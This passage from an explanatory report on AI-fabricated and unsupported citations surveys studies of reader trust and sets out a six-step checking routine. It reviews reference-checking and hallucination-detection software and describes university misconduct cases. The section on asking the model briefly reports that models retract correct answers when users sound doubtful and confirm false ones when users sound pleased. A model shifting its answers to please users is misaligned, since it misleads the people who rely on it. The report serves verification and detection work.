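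Other studies found even less clicking. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that participants checked the citations for 9.8% of the answers that had any. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) told 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked even the most-used references only about 12% of the time. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with Google's AI summary. That last figure probably overstates the neglect in professional work, because many everyday searches hardly need checking. However, researchers are not obviously more careful. In the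 survey by Xu and colleagues, 86.7% said they verified references, but many of them also admitted to pasting without checking.

References make an answer more convincing even when nobody opens them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found in an experiment with 4,927 Americans that reference links raised trust in AI search results just as much when the links were broken or invented. Ding and colleagues found that even citations picked at random raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

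General warnings do little to change this. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases and then showed them a contrary diagnosis attributed to ChatGPT. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one. They usually kept their diagnosis even without a warning, so the warning had little room to make a difference. But Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies in several settings and also concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one 77-person experiment they summarise, people who relied too heavily on a model sometimes accepted false statements even after hesitating over them.

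Warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising. In a small experiment reported in *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), people facing heavily hallucinated answers were right 81% of the time with a tailored warning and 56% with none. General training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors still scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given sound ones. None of these studies tested a fixed checking routine, but a routine does not depend on the reader sensing that something is wrong.

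### Six steps

The steps below are ordered from quickest to slowest. Steps 1 to 3 check whether the work exists, and steps 4 to 6 check whether it supports the claim. The journalists who checked suspicious papers for Naddaf and Quill used a similar order for the first part. They tried the link or DOI, then a web search, then the cited journal's archives, and called a reference invalid only if all three failed.

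1. Paste the DOI into the search box on the DOI Foundation's website, and compare the title of the page that opens with the title in the reference. This takes seconds and often settles whether the work exists. A working link is not enough, because models sometimes give an invented article the DOI of a real one on another subject. A dead link does not prove fabrication, since models also attach wrong DOIs to real works. Many books, reports and older articles have no DOI at all.

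2. Search for the exact title, in quotation marks, in a library catalogue or on the publisher's website. A general search engine also finds pages that merely mention a title. If the search fails, try a few distinctive words, because the reference may contain a typing error or the title of an earlier version. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran 100 references from two academic search tools through checking software. It flagged seven as particularly suspicious, and all seven turned out to be real works with faulty details, such as a missing DOI or the wrong first author. Catalogues also miss some small journals, especially those in other languages, so the right verdict is sometimes "unable to check".

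3. Look at the author's own publication list, and then at the journal's contents page for the volume and pages given. If a different article occupies those pages, at least part of the reference is wrong. The publication list may reveal which work the writer meant. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, learned that a dental journal had cited a paper of his that he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature* and a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. His publication list would have cleared this up. A well-known author is no reassurance. Zhao and colleagues found that when the names in fabricated references belonged to real researchers, those researchers had 69% more publications than the authors of comparable real references.

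4. Open the work and find the passage. An abstract leaves out most of the details that people cite, and a summary on another website may contain the same error as the draft. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that four popular AI search engines cited pages that were themselves AI-generated, so a link can lead from one model's text to another's. Check the publisher's page for a retraction or correction too. If the full text is behind a paywall, a library can often obtain it. Until then, mark the claim as unchecked.

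5. Compare the claim with the passage. Check whom the researchers studied, what they measured, and how firmly they stated the result. Matching keywords can mislead, because a passage may describe somebody else's finding, or a view that the author goes on to reject, so read the paragraphs around it. It helps to put the passage into one's own words before rereading the claim.

6. Compare quotations word for word, and trace figures to the original table. For a speech, that means the minutes or a recording. A text search can miss a genuine quotation in a scanned document, or one that runs across a line break. For a figure, check the year, the unit and what the percentage is a percentage of. Even an abstract can misreport its own study, as happened with the mental health experiment in the previous section.

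If a fact has no reference, the checker first has to work out who could have established it. For example, a statistics office can publish a truancy rate, and a council's minutes can record a vote. If several websites give the same number, they may all have copied it from one page, so the checker should follow their links back to the earliest source and begin at step 4.

### Two worked cases

The fabricated reference in this example comes from a US government report on children's health, published in May 2025. The report claimed that roughly 20–25% of adolescents had anxiety symptoms and 15–20% had depressive symptoms, citing a *JAMA Pediatrics* article on how American teenagers' mental health and substance use had changed during the pandemic. Tuquero (2025) describes the checks in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

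The unsupported citation is an invented sentence about a real article, the trial of warnings by Kıyak and colleagues:

Even after a warning that ChatGPT "often makes mistakes", 16% of medical students in one study accepted its wrong diagnoses (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026).

| Step | Fabricated reference | Unsupported citation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. DOI | An error page: "DOI not found" | Belongs to the right article, and the title matches |
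| 2. Exact title | No such article | The article exists |
| 3. Author and journal | The volume and issue lead to an article with another title and other authors | Volume 60, issue 2, pages 138–142 are all correct |
| 4. Passage | No work to open | The results are easy to find |
| 5. Claim against passage | No passage to compare | The students gave the advice little weight, and the cases were ambiguous |
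| 6. Quotations and figures | The percentages need another source | The quotation has a changed word, and the 16% has the wrong meaning |

The fabricated reference fails every check of whether it exists, but those checks don't show whether the claim is true. The government's corrected version cited a report from KFF, a health policy organisation, which gave 21% for anxiety symptoms and 17% for depressive symptoms in 2021 and 2022. Both figures fall within the ranges in the original sentence. Elsewhere in the government's report, a claim that doctors overprescribed drugs in 25–40% of mild asthma cases also rested on a non-existent article, and the corrected version dropped the figures. A writer who finds a fabricated reference therefore has to find a real source for the claim or delete the claim.

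The second case passes the first three steps, and the article's title seems to fit. The first problem is the phrase "trust ChatGPT too much". Kıyak and colleagues measured how far the students moved towards the advice and got 0.15, compared with an average of 0.30 in earlier studies of advice-taking. They concluded that the students gave the advice too little weight. The diagnoses were not "wrong" either, because each case contained signs of both conditions. The warning read "ChatGPT can make mistakes", without "often". The 16% is the rate at which diagnoses changed in the group that saw the warning. Each student judged three cases, so it is apparently a share of diagnoses, not of students, which the article's tables would confirm. The article does support the claim that a warning made no measurable difference to how often 186 medical students adopted a diagnosis attributed to ChatGPT.

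### Why a Google Scholar entry is not proof

When a paper cites a work that Google Scholar cannot find, Scholar may create an entry from the reference alone, usually with the label "CITATION" and no link to a text. Many real books and old reports have entries like this, but so do some works that do not exist.

In their audit of scientific papers, Zhao and colleagues looked for references that they could not link to any real publication but that already appeared in Google Scholar because other papers had cited them. The rate of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they examined. A title that appears in Google Scholar may therefore still be fabricated. Even several citations do not prove that the publication exists, because each author may have copied the reference from an earlier paper or received it from a model.

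Google Scholar is still a good way to find a work, provided the checker follows the entry to a publisher, library or archive that holds the text. The citation details also need checking because, as Tay notes, Scholar sometimes merges versions of a work, so its "Cite" button can give the wrong year or journal for a real article.

### Leftover marks

Some documents contain traces of a chatbot. The *Washington Post* found "oaicite" in some of the web addresses in the children's health report, and ChatGPT users have reported seeing the same text in its output. Links copied from ChatGPT can contain a tag beginning "utm_source=chatgpt", which lets a website's owner see where a visitor came from.

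An "oaicite" mark is good evidence that the reference passed through ChatGPT at some point. The link tag is weaker evidence, because it shows only that somebody probably copied the address from ChatGPT or from a person who had. Neither mark shows who wrote the surrounding text or that the reference is false, since ChatGPT can find real pages when it searches the web. A reference without these marks may still have come from ChatGPT, because anyone can delete them and many answers never contain any.

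A mark is still a reason to check the whole list, because it suggests the writer pasted material without reading it closely. Similarly, according to Tay, the preprint archive arXiv treats chatbot comments left in a manuscript as evidence that the authors did not check the model's output, and may ban those authors from submitting for a year.

### Asking the model, or a detector

Many people check a model's answer by asking the same model about it. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) analysed students' comments on how they spot hallucinations. Of the comments that mentioned verification, 70% described consulting another source and 30% going back to the same model, for example to ask how confident it was.

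A model's confirmation is weak evidence because it comes from the same process as the original answer. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which models changed their answers when users challenged them, rephrased the question or repeated it. A model may therefore retract a correct reference when the user sounds doubtful, or confirm a false one when the user sounds pleased. It may also add an explanation, which made people more likely to accept a wrong answer in Kim and colleagues' own experiment.

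If a model gives a different author or year when asked again in a new conversation, it was probably guessing the first time. The SimpleQA experiment described earlier used this principle, and scores improved when models abstained after two answers disagreed. Agreement is much weaker evidence, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Asking for a link or a page number is more useful because the user can check it.

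Software that detects AI-written text cannot be used to check a particular reference, because it only estimates from the style of the prose whether a model wrote the text. A person can write every sentence of a report and still paste in a fabricated reference, and a model can accurately summarize a document it was given. AI-assisted papers tend to contain more fabricated references, so a detector might help an editor decide which manuscripts to examine first.

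### When time is short

Few people can take every reference through all six steps. A sensible compromise is to take the whole list through steps 1 and 2, which are quick and which software can partly automate, and to save the reading for claims that would change the conclusion or the decision if they were false. An official with an hour to check a briefing on free bus travel should spend it on the study cited as evidence that the scheme works, and leave the history of bus fares until last. The next priority is quotations from named people and exact figures, followed by references to obscure or very recent work, where models make the most errors.

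For the remaining claims, checking a random sample shows roughly how bad a document is but can easily miss a single error. Suppose a report has 40 references, two of them fabricated, and a colleague checks ten at random. The chance of missing the first fabricated reference is 30 in 40, and the chance of then missing the second is 29 in 39. Multiplying these gives a 56% chance of missing both. The table gives the chance of catching at least one.

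| References checked, out of 40 | 1 faulty | 2 faulty | 10 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 24% | 78% |
| 10 | 25% | 44% | 96% |
| 20 | 50% | 76% | over 99% |
| 30 | 75% | 94% | over 99% |

Checking ten references will almost certainly reveal a problem if a quarter of the list is false. But most published papers with fabricated references contain only one or two, which a sample of ten will probably miss. This is why it makes sense to check that every reference exists, and to use a sample only for the slower task of checking whether the works support the claims. The figures also assume that the checker recognises every fault in the sample, which is harder when a cited work exists but doesn't support the claim.

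The sample has to be random, because the first ten references in a document often support the introduction, where a writer is likely to cite famous works that models get right. For a large collection, such as a department's reports from a whole year, if a random sample of *n* items contains no faults, the true share of faulty items is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A clean sample of 60 suggests a rate below 5%, and a clean sample of 300 suggests a rate below 1%. If the sample contains a fabricated reference, the writer evidently did not check the whole list, so the checker should stop sampling and check every reference.

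## Software that checks references and claims

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks ten references in about 11 seconds, so a list of 40 takes less than a minute. The program looks for each cited work and compares its details with the reference, but it cannot tell whether the work supports the sentence that cites it. Other programs read the source and compare it with the claim. A third kind uses no source and instead asks a model the same question several times, treating disagreement between the answers as a warning. Each approach misses some errors and raises some false alarms, and where errors are rare, the false alarms can easily outnumber the errors found.

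### Matching references to databases

A reference matcher takes in a document, usually a PDF, and returns a list of references that it could not confirm. Most matchers work in roughly the same way:

1. The program separates the references from one another and splits each into title, authors, year, journal and DOI.
2. It searches for the title or DOI in databases such as Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, or Semantic Scholar. Some programs also search the web.
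3. It compares each detail with the closest record it found, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and common abbreviations.
4. It flags the reference if no record is similar enough.

The designer has to decide how closely a cited title must match a real one. Suppose a database contains a real article called "Fare-Free Buses and Traffic in Mid-Sized Towns". The fabricated title from the Eastmere brief, "Fare-Free Buses and Truancy in Mid-Sized Towns", has six of the same seven words, or 86%. A matcher that accepts an overlap of 80% would pass the fabrication, while one that requires 90% would catch it but would also flag an honest author's reference if one word of the real title were mistyped.

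CiteAudit is strict about titles but more lenient about authors' initials and about the year and journal of a preprint that was later published. It first checks a store of references it has already verified, then the web, and finally Google Scholar and publishers' pages. If any of the main details still does not match the record, it labels the reference "fake", so the label covers corrupted references as well as fabricated ones.

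Shi and colleagues tested the software on 2,889 correct and 467 faulty references collected from real papers and preprints. They compared it with GPTZero's reference checker and with general-purpose models.

| Program | Faulty references caught (recall) | Correct references wrongly flagged | Flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95% | 5% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 46% |
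| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% | 21% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% | 20% |

Shi and colleagues also ran a larger test with faulty references they made by altering real ones. GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms in this test, but it flagged nearly half of the correct references in the test above. They argue that their artificial errors are realistic because GPTZero caught 72% of the faulty references in both tests. That is a fair point about detection, but GPTZero's false alarms rose from 17% in the artificial test to 47% in the real one. A vendor's score on artificial references may therefore be a reasonable guide to how many fakes its product will catch, but a poor one to how many genuine references it will flag.

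Most commercial checkers return only "real" or "fake". CiteTracer, which Li, Lin and Ma (2026) describe in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, has a third verdict, "potential", for references that a person should look at. It applies, for example, when an author is listed as Kate in one place and Katherine in another, when no database records the page numbers, or when the source is not an academic publication. On 2,450 test references, CiteTracer caught 99.8% of the faulty ones, and 97% of its "hallucinated" verdicts were right.

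Those figures are for references supplied as a clean data file. When CiteTracer read them from a PDF, the share of genuine references that it labelled hallucinated rose from 3% to 7%. Splitting up a printed reference list is hard because styles vary and entries run across columns and pages. A parser using fixed rules got the authors right in 86% of references, and adding a language model raised this to 98%. Li, Lin and Ma note that the parsers in existing tools drop entries and occasionally add false details, so a checker can flag an error that it introduced.

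They also ran CiteTracer on 957 references that the organisers of two conferences had already judged to be fabricated. It labelled 929 "hallucinated" and 28 "potential", so none passed as real. The result is impressive, but the set contained no genuine references, so the test could not measure false alarms. Both research teams also designed the tests on which their own tools came first, and GPTZero might do better on a test designed by its own developers.

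### Works that the databases miss

A matcher can only confirm references that its databases contain. In the audit of 111 million references described earlier, more than half of those that the first search failed to match were not academic works. Zhao and colleagues also mention media outlets and non-English journals as common sources of false alarms.

Books, older reports and grey literature (material that ministries, charities and companies issue without a commercial publisher) cause similar problems. A government report may exist only as a PDF on a website that the department has since reorganised. Foreign-language titles are also difficult because they may be cited in the original language, in translation or in different transliterations.

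The published scores show little about how well matchers handle such works. The genuine references in CiteTracer's main test came from indexes of academic papers, chiefly Crossref and the computer science index DBLP, which are among the places a matcher would look. In a second test, CiteTracer correctly classified 97.5% of 1,000 biomedical references, but these also came from academic indexes. Li, Lin and Ma left non-academic sources out of the main test because the program labels them all "potential".

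Marking a blog post as unresolved is accurate, but it leaves the checking to the reader. A policy brief might cite eight journal articles, twelve government reports, six books and four sets of council minutes. Matching software would probably verify the eight articles in seconds and leave much of the rest unresolved, and somebody would have to look those up in library catalogues and on the issuing bodies' websites. A tool that can only label references real or fake is riskier here, because it may label a genuine ministry report fake.

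### Comparing a claim with its source

To check whether a source supports a claim, a program needs the sentence that makes the claim and the text of the work it cites. Measuring how similar the two texts are takes the least computation, but it works poorly because sentences with opposite meanings can use nearly the same words, such as "free buses cut truancy" and "free buses did not cut truancy". *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested checkers based on this kind of similarity. The checkers separated true from false answers perfectly when the false ones were answers to other questions, but on a set of realistic hallucinations they wrongly flagged every faithful answer.

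BibAgent (Li, Lin and colleagues, *BIBAGENT*, January 2026) uses similarity only to find the relevant passage. It links each citation in the text to its entry in the reference list and tries to obtain the full work. It then selects the ten paragraphs most similar to the claim, narrows them to three, and slides a three-sentence window across them. For each window, a small language model estimates the probability that the passage implies the claim and the probability that it contradicts it. If either exceeds 90%, BibAgent gives a verdict. Otherwise it adds the sentences around the claim and tries again. If the case is still unresolved, a larger model judges it several times. If fewer than 60% of those judgements agree, BibAgent returns "undecidable" and shows the passages to the user.

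Many works sit behind a paywall. For these, BibAgent collects freely available papers that cite the same work and extracts what each of them says about it. It groups similar descriptions into statements and gives each statement a weight, which is larger if the papers behind it are much cited. Each statement then votes +1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither:

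score = v₁ × w₁ + v₂ × w₂ + …

where v is a statement's vote, w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a statement with a weight of 0.6 contradicts the claim, one with 0.3 is neutral and one with 0.1 supports it. The score is −0.6 + 0 + 0.1 = −0.5. BibAgent reports a miscitation below −0.3, support above 0.3 and "undecidable" in between, and it gives no verdict on fewer than six papers.

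The method is ingenious, but it measures what other authors say about a work, and they can be wrong. If most of them have copied the same misreading, the vote will confirm it and flag an author who read the work correctly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reproduce collective misconceptions and may favour prestigious journals.

The test of BibAgent used 6,350 false claims about 254 recent papers, each from a different subject category. A language model wrote the claims, and a second model and human experts checked them. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method spotted the problem and explained it correctly. In the comparison, the same model either received the whole paper at once or, for paywalled works, searched the web.

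| Model | Full text, model alone | Full text, BibAgent | Paywalled, model with web search | Paywalled, BibAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1 | 98.8 | 36.2 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94.3 | 100.0 | 34.4 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 94.8 | 22.1 | 66.5 |

The test's design makes these scores look better than a user's experience would be. Each method had three attempts at every case and succeeded if any one of them was right. A program that is right 60% of the time on a single attempt would score about 94% this way if its attempts were independent. Every claim in the set was false, so the scores don't measure how often BibAgent flags a sound citation. For paywalled works, the test also left out the subtler errors, which nobody could settle without reading the source. The comparison between methods still holds because they all faced the same test, and it suggests that a model checks a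 citation better when software first finds the right passage for it.

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026), also from January, checks citations at an earlier point, while the model is writing them. In the study, two small open models from Meta wrote long reports from up to 15 supplied documents, with a source number after each statement. For each number, FACTUM measures activity in two parts of the network, one that draws on the supplied documents and one that draws on facts stored during training. Its four scores capture, among other things, how well the citation fits the documents and whether the two parts push the answer in the same direction. A simple statistical model turns the scores into a warning.

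On the larger of the two models, FACTUM detected 69% of the unsupported citations, but only 33% of its warnings were correct. An earlier method of the same kind achieved 20%, and random warnings would have been correct about 19% of the time, because that was the share of citations that were unsupported. FACTUM's AUROC, a common measure of detector performance, was 0.737. This is the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported citation gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

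It is more useful at present as research than as a product. Earlier work had blamed unsupported citations on models relying too much on memory, but Dassen and colleagues found that activity in the memory-related part was stronger when the citation was correct. Only someone with access to a model's internal workings can run FACTUM, which rules out users of ChatGPT and anyone holding a finished document. (The paper also contains a deliberately false citation of Shakespeare's *Sonnets*, in support of a claim about trust, and reveals it on the last page.)

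### Asking the same question again

If a model gives a different answer each time it is asked the same question, it is probably guessing. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, applies this idea to whole passages. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), SelfCheckGPT generates several versions of an answer and looks for sentences that the other versions contradict. It needs no database or source, so it can be used on questions that no reference work covers.

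A model can give the same answer in different words, and a program that compares text would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. In June 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a solution in *Nature*, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It builds on a 2023 paper by Lorenz Kuhn and others in the group. The software puts the same question to the model about ten times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups. It uses a second language model to check whether two answers imply each other, and groups them together if they do.

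In the simplest version, the spread, or semantic entropy, is:

SE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on, and ln is the natural logarithm. (The full version weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it, and performs about equally well.)

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the year of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which was 2001. Six of the answers are 2002, three are 2001 and one is 2005. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. The table compares this with other possible results.

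| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Warning? |
|---|---|---|
| All say 2001 (right) | 0 | No |
| Six say 2002, three 2001, one 2005 | 0.90 | Probably, depending on the threshold |
| Ten different years | 2.30 | Yes |
| All say 2002 (wrong) | 0 | No |

The last row shows the method's main weakness. Entropy measures how much the answers differ from one another and doesn't compare them with the facts. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text will repeat it every time and score zero, the same as a model that gives the correct answer every time. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024).

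Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, while three rival methods scored about 0.69 or 0.70. To check a longer text, the researchers had software break GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims, turn each claim into questions, and have GPT-4 answer each question three more times. The method raised some false alarms. When a model answered "1998" on some attempts and "1 October 1998" on others, the software grouped these answers separately and reported uncertainty, although both were right.

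Those models are now old, and later results are much weaker. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on seven sets of questions, including sets on finance and handwritten cheques. Standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, which is little better than guessing. Depending on the question set, 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations across the models they studied had all their answers in one group, and therefore an entropy of zero.

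Some of the failure probably came from how Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, grouped the answers. They grouped them by overall similarity instead of checking whether each implied the other, so two summaries that differed only in a company's name could easily end up in the same group. When they used a measure that kept the finer differences between answers, the AUROC for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.49 to 0.75 on the financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on the cheques. The low scores are therefore not good evidence that the models nearly always repeated the same wrong answer.

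Consistent errors are still a problem. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some sets of questions, nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. In long answers, a model that has made one false statement also builds on it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy in long answers from four small open models. Entropy was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run, and these follow-on errors were nearly four times as common as first errors. A program that looks for uncertainty may therefore flag the first error in a paragraph and miss the ones that depend on it.

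One way to detect hallucinations is to check the probability the model gave each word, since it may repeat an answer while assigning it a low probability. Pawar and colleagues' score of this kind had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.81 for GPT-5.4. But when all the answers fell in one group, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations, depending on the question set, looked more certain than a typical correct answer. Rewording the question can also expose some errors, but not what Kim and colleagues call confabulation, which persists under any rewording and which only an outside source will expose.

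The amount of computing also matters, since ten answers take about ten times as much as one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduced the number of answers needed by 41% on average. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained a small program to estimate the entropy from the model's internal state.

All these methods suit a company that runs a chatbot better than a person reading a report. The reader rarely knows which model generated a sentence or what prompt the author used, and so cannot run the prompt again.

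### Why most flags can be wrong

GPTZero's precision was 20% in Shi and colleagues' test and 67% when Li, Lin and Ma tested it on PDFs. It raised fewer false alarms in the second test, but its precision was higher mainly because 53% of the references were faulty, compared with 14% in the first. Precision depends on how common errors are as well as on how good the checker is, and fabricated references are rare in most collections.

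Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references on arXiv in August 2025 were fabricated, or 39 in every 10,000. A checker with a recall of 95% that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine references would be better than any program in the table above. In 10,000 references, it would catch about 37 of the 39 fabricated ones, but it would also flag about 100 of the 9,961 genuine ones. Only about 37 of its 137 flags, or 27%, would be correct.

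In general:

precision = (recall × share faulty) / (recall × share faulty + false-alarm rate × share sound)

The next table applies this formula to a checker with 95% recall.

| Share of references that are faulty | Precision if 0.1% of sound ones are flagged | If 1% are flagged | If 5% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39% (arXiv) | 79% | 27% | 7% |
| 1.91% (SSRN) | 95% | 65% | 27% |
| 14% (CiteAudit's test) | 99% | 94% | 75% |

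The bottom right-hand figure is close to CiteAudit's published result. If CiteAudit had the same error rates on arXiv papers, about 14 in every 15 references it flagged would not be fabricated, so anyone who took a flag to mean that a source was invented would usually be wrong. This measure is slightly unfair to CiteAudit, which also looks for corrupted references. These are much more common than fabricated ones, and an author will want to correct them too.

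The problem is less severe for claim checkers because unsupported citations are more common. Li and colleagues cite studies in which 10% to 25% of citations misquoted their source. If 20% of citations are unsupported, and a checker catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, two out of three flags are correct.

A matcher with 27% precision is worth using because it reduces 10,000 references to 137 that somebody must still look up, and only two fabricated references remain among the 9,863 it passed. Running a second matcher over the flagged references helps only a little, since both programs probably search the same databases and miss the same documents, such as ministry reports.

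False alarms also add up for individual authors. Scientific papers now cite more than 45 works on average. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of genuine references, an author with 45 genuine references has a 36% chance of at least one flag. At 5%, the chance is 90%. In practice, a historian who cites old books in Polish will get many more flags than a computer scientist who cites recent conference papers.

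A flag is therefore a reason to check, not a finding of misconduct. This matters more now that publishers and conferences have begun to screen submissions with such tools. Li, Lin and Ma ask editors to verify every flagged reference by hand before acting on it, and not to treat an error as proof of intent. Li and colleagues likewise recommend that nobody use BibAgent's output as the sole basis for a sanction. An editor or tutor can look the work up and, if that fails, ask the author for a copy, since an author who has read an obscure report can usually produce it.

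## Consequences for students, researchers and universities

When a tutor cannot find a work listed in a student's bibliography, the university has to decide whether the student cheated or made a mistake. Penalties in recent cases range from a zero for one essay to a three-year suspension. Published authors risk retraction, and a professor in Hong Kong gave up a senior post. False references also make work for people who never used a model, such as the librarians and editors who search for the cited works.

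### Students accused of misconduct

In April 2025 Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore investigated three students over non-existent citations in their essays for a course on health and politics. The instructor had banned AI tools for written work and warned that anyone who used them would get zero, the mark all three students received. In Mothership's *NTU fails 3 students for GenAI usage, students say they didn't cheat* (2025), two of them dispute the finding. One said she had made three slips in her bibliography and had used an online tool only to sort it alphabetically. She gave the university her drafts and the document's version history. The other said she had used ChatGPT only to format her bibliography and had volunteered this. She admitted negligence but not "academic fraud", a label she feared would put off employers. NTU replied that all three essays contained references,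 links or statistics that did not exist.

The third student lost 10 marks, then got a zero and accepted it, according to Malay Mail (2025). In July an appeal panel upheld the zero of one of the women. She was apparently the first student, since the other woman had already lost her appeal. NTU (2025) stated that the panel had found 14 false citations or data in her essay and did not consider them mere typing errors. Drafts and a version history can show that a student wrote the prose, but they do not explain why a cited source cannot be found.

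An innocent explanation is easier to test when the student can produce the real source. In England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) handles students' complaints about universities. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes a postgraduate whose essay contained hallucinated references and was, according to the detection software Turnitin, largely AI-generated. The student denied using AI, blamed the errors on the large number of sources, and supplied the correct sources along with earlier drafts. The university failed the student on the module, largely because of the fake references. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why it found the student's evidence unpersuasive. The university then offered to consider the case afresh, and the student accepted, though this did not itself clear the student.

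A student can also submit invented material without meaning to deceive anyone. SUHF's *Fall 4 Felaktiga AI genererade citat* (2024), a case summary from the association of Swedish universities, describes a student who used ChatGPT to find quotations for a take-home exam, but ChatGPT invented them. The university's disciplinary board suspended the student for six weeks for attempting to mislead the examiners. The student had believed that ChatGPT worked like a search engine, and said that no clear rule prohibited using it. An administrative court overturned the suspension because the university had not sufficiently shown that the student deliberately tried to mislead, and the appeal court agreed.

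At Stellenbosch University in South Africa, a student's misunderstanding of AI tools seems to have softened the penalty for misconduct. The university's *Central Disciplinary Committee outcome* (2026) records that a doctoral student pleaded guilty to improper use of AI in a dissertation that contained hallucinated references. The committee attributed this to a misunderstanding of AI tools, "especially with referencing". It imposed a 12-month suspension that takes effect only if the student commits similar misconduct again. The student also had to apologise to the supervisors in writing and take a research ethics module. The committee recommended removing the false references and continuing with the examination, so the student could still graduate.

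The University of Toronto imposed the longest suspension among these cases, but not only for the references. *Case No. 1676*, decided in February 2026, concerns a term paper from late 2023. The instructor doubted that the student could have written it and noticed that it had very few citations, so he asked for a new version. The student added many citations, but the instructor found that many of the sources did not match the ideas they were cited for. The student at first defended the citations in detail, then admitted that they were "concocted". The student also admitted to plagiarising the original paper and to having a friend sign the attendance sheets.

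The tribunal gave the student a zero for the course, a three-year suspension and a four-year note on the transcript. It backdated the suspension by 15 months, as both sides had proposed. The case shows how seriously a university may treat false citations, but the decision does not mention AI, so it is not evidence that a model produced them.

The standard of proof also varies, so the same bibliography could lead to a penalty in one country and not in another. OIA's *Casework note* requires the university to prove misconduct on the balance of probability. The Toronto tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence". A student appealing to the Netherlands' Open Universiteit argued that fraud must be proved beyond reasonable doubt, and blamed the faulty sources in a thesis partly on the reference manager EndNote.

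The OIA recommends that universities ask for notes and drafts, and suggests an oral examination on the content of the work. It also expects universities to explain why a lighter penalty would not be enough. At Toronto Metropolitan University, however, the ombudsperson found that some instructors had penalised students without taking their suspicions to the academic integrity office, according to the student newspaper The Eyeopener (2026).

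It is hard to say how common such cases are. The OIA still receives few complaints about AI, though universities tell it that their caseloads are rising. RNZ (2025) reported that about half of the confirmed breaches at Australian Catholic University in 2024 involved unauthorised or undisclosed AI, including AI-produced references. The university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. Neither figure separates false references from other uses of AI.

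### A professor's name on a student's paper

On 17 October 2025 the journal *China Population and Development Studies* published "Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong". Its first author was Bai Yiming, a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong. The corresponding author, who answers to the journal for a paper, was Paul Yip, a professor and associate dean of social sciences. At least 20 of the paper's 61 references appeared not to exist, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). The Standard's *HKU PhD students paper under investigation over suspected AI generated references* reports about 24 questionable references.

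Yip apologised. He explained that the lead author had used AI to help with the references and had not verified them, according to Ngo (2025) in *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*. Yip said he learned of the problem only when the allegations circulated online, but he was unusually well placed to notice it because one of the references named him as a co-author. The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation* reports that this article, "The Effects of Delayed Marriage on Fertility in Hong Kong", was not in the journal issue cited.

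A notice about the paper initially stated that "the core argument chain is independent of reference issues". The journal nevertheless opened an investigation and retracted the paper on 15 December, at Yip's request. Two days later, the university announced it had confirmed that some of the cited publications did not exist, that AI had generated them, and that the student had not disclosed this, as quoted in RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025). Yip stepped down as associate dean and left the research committees of the faculty and the university. The statement announced no change to his professorship, although the headline of Ngo's article could suggest otherwise. The student faced separate disciplinary procedures.

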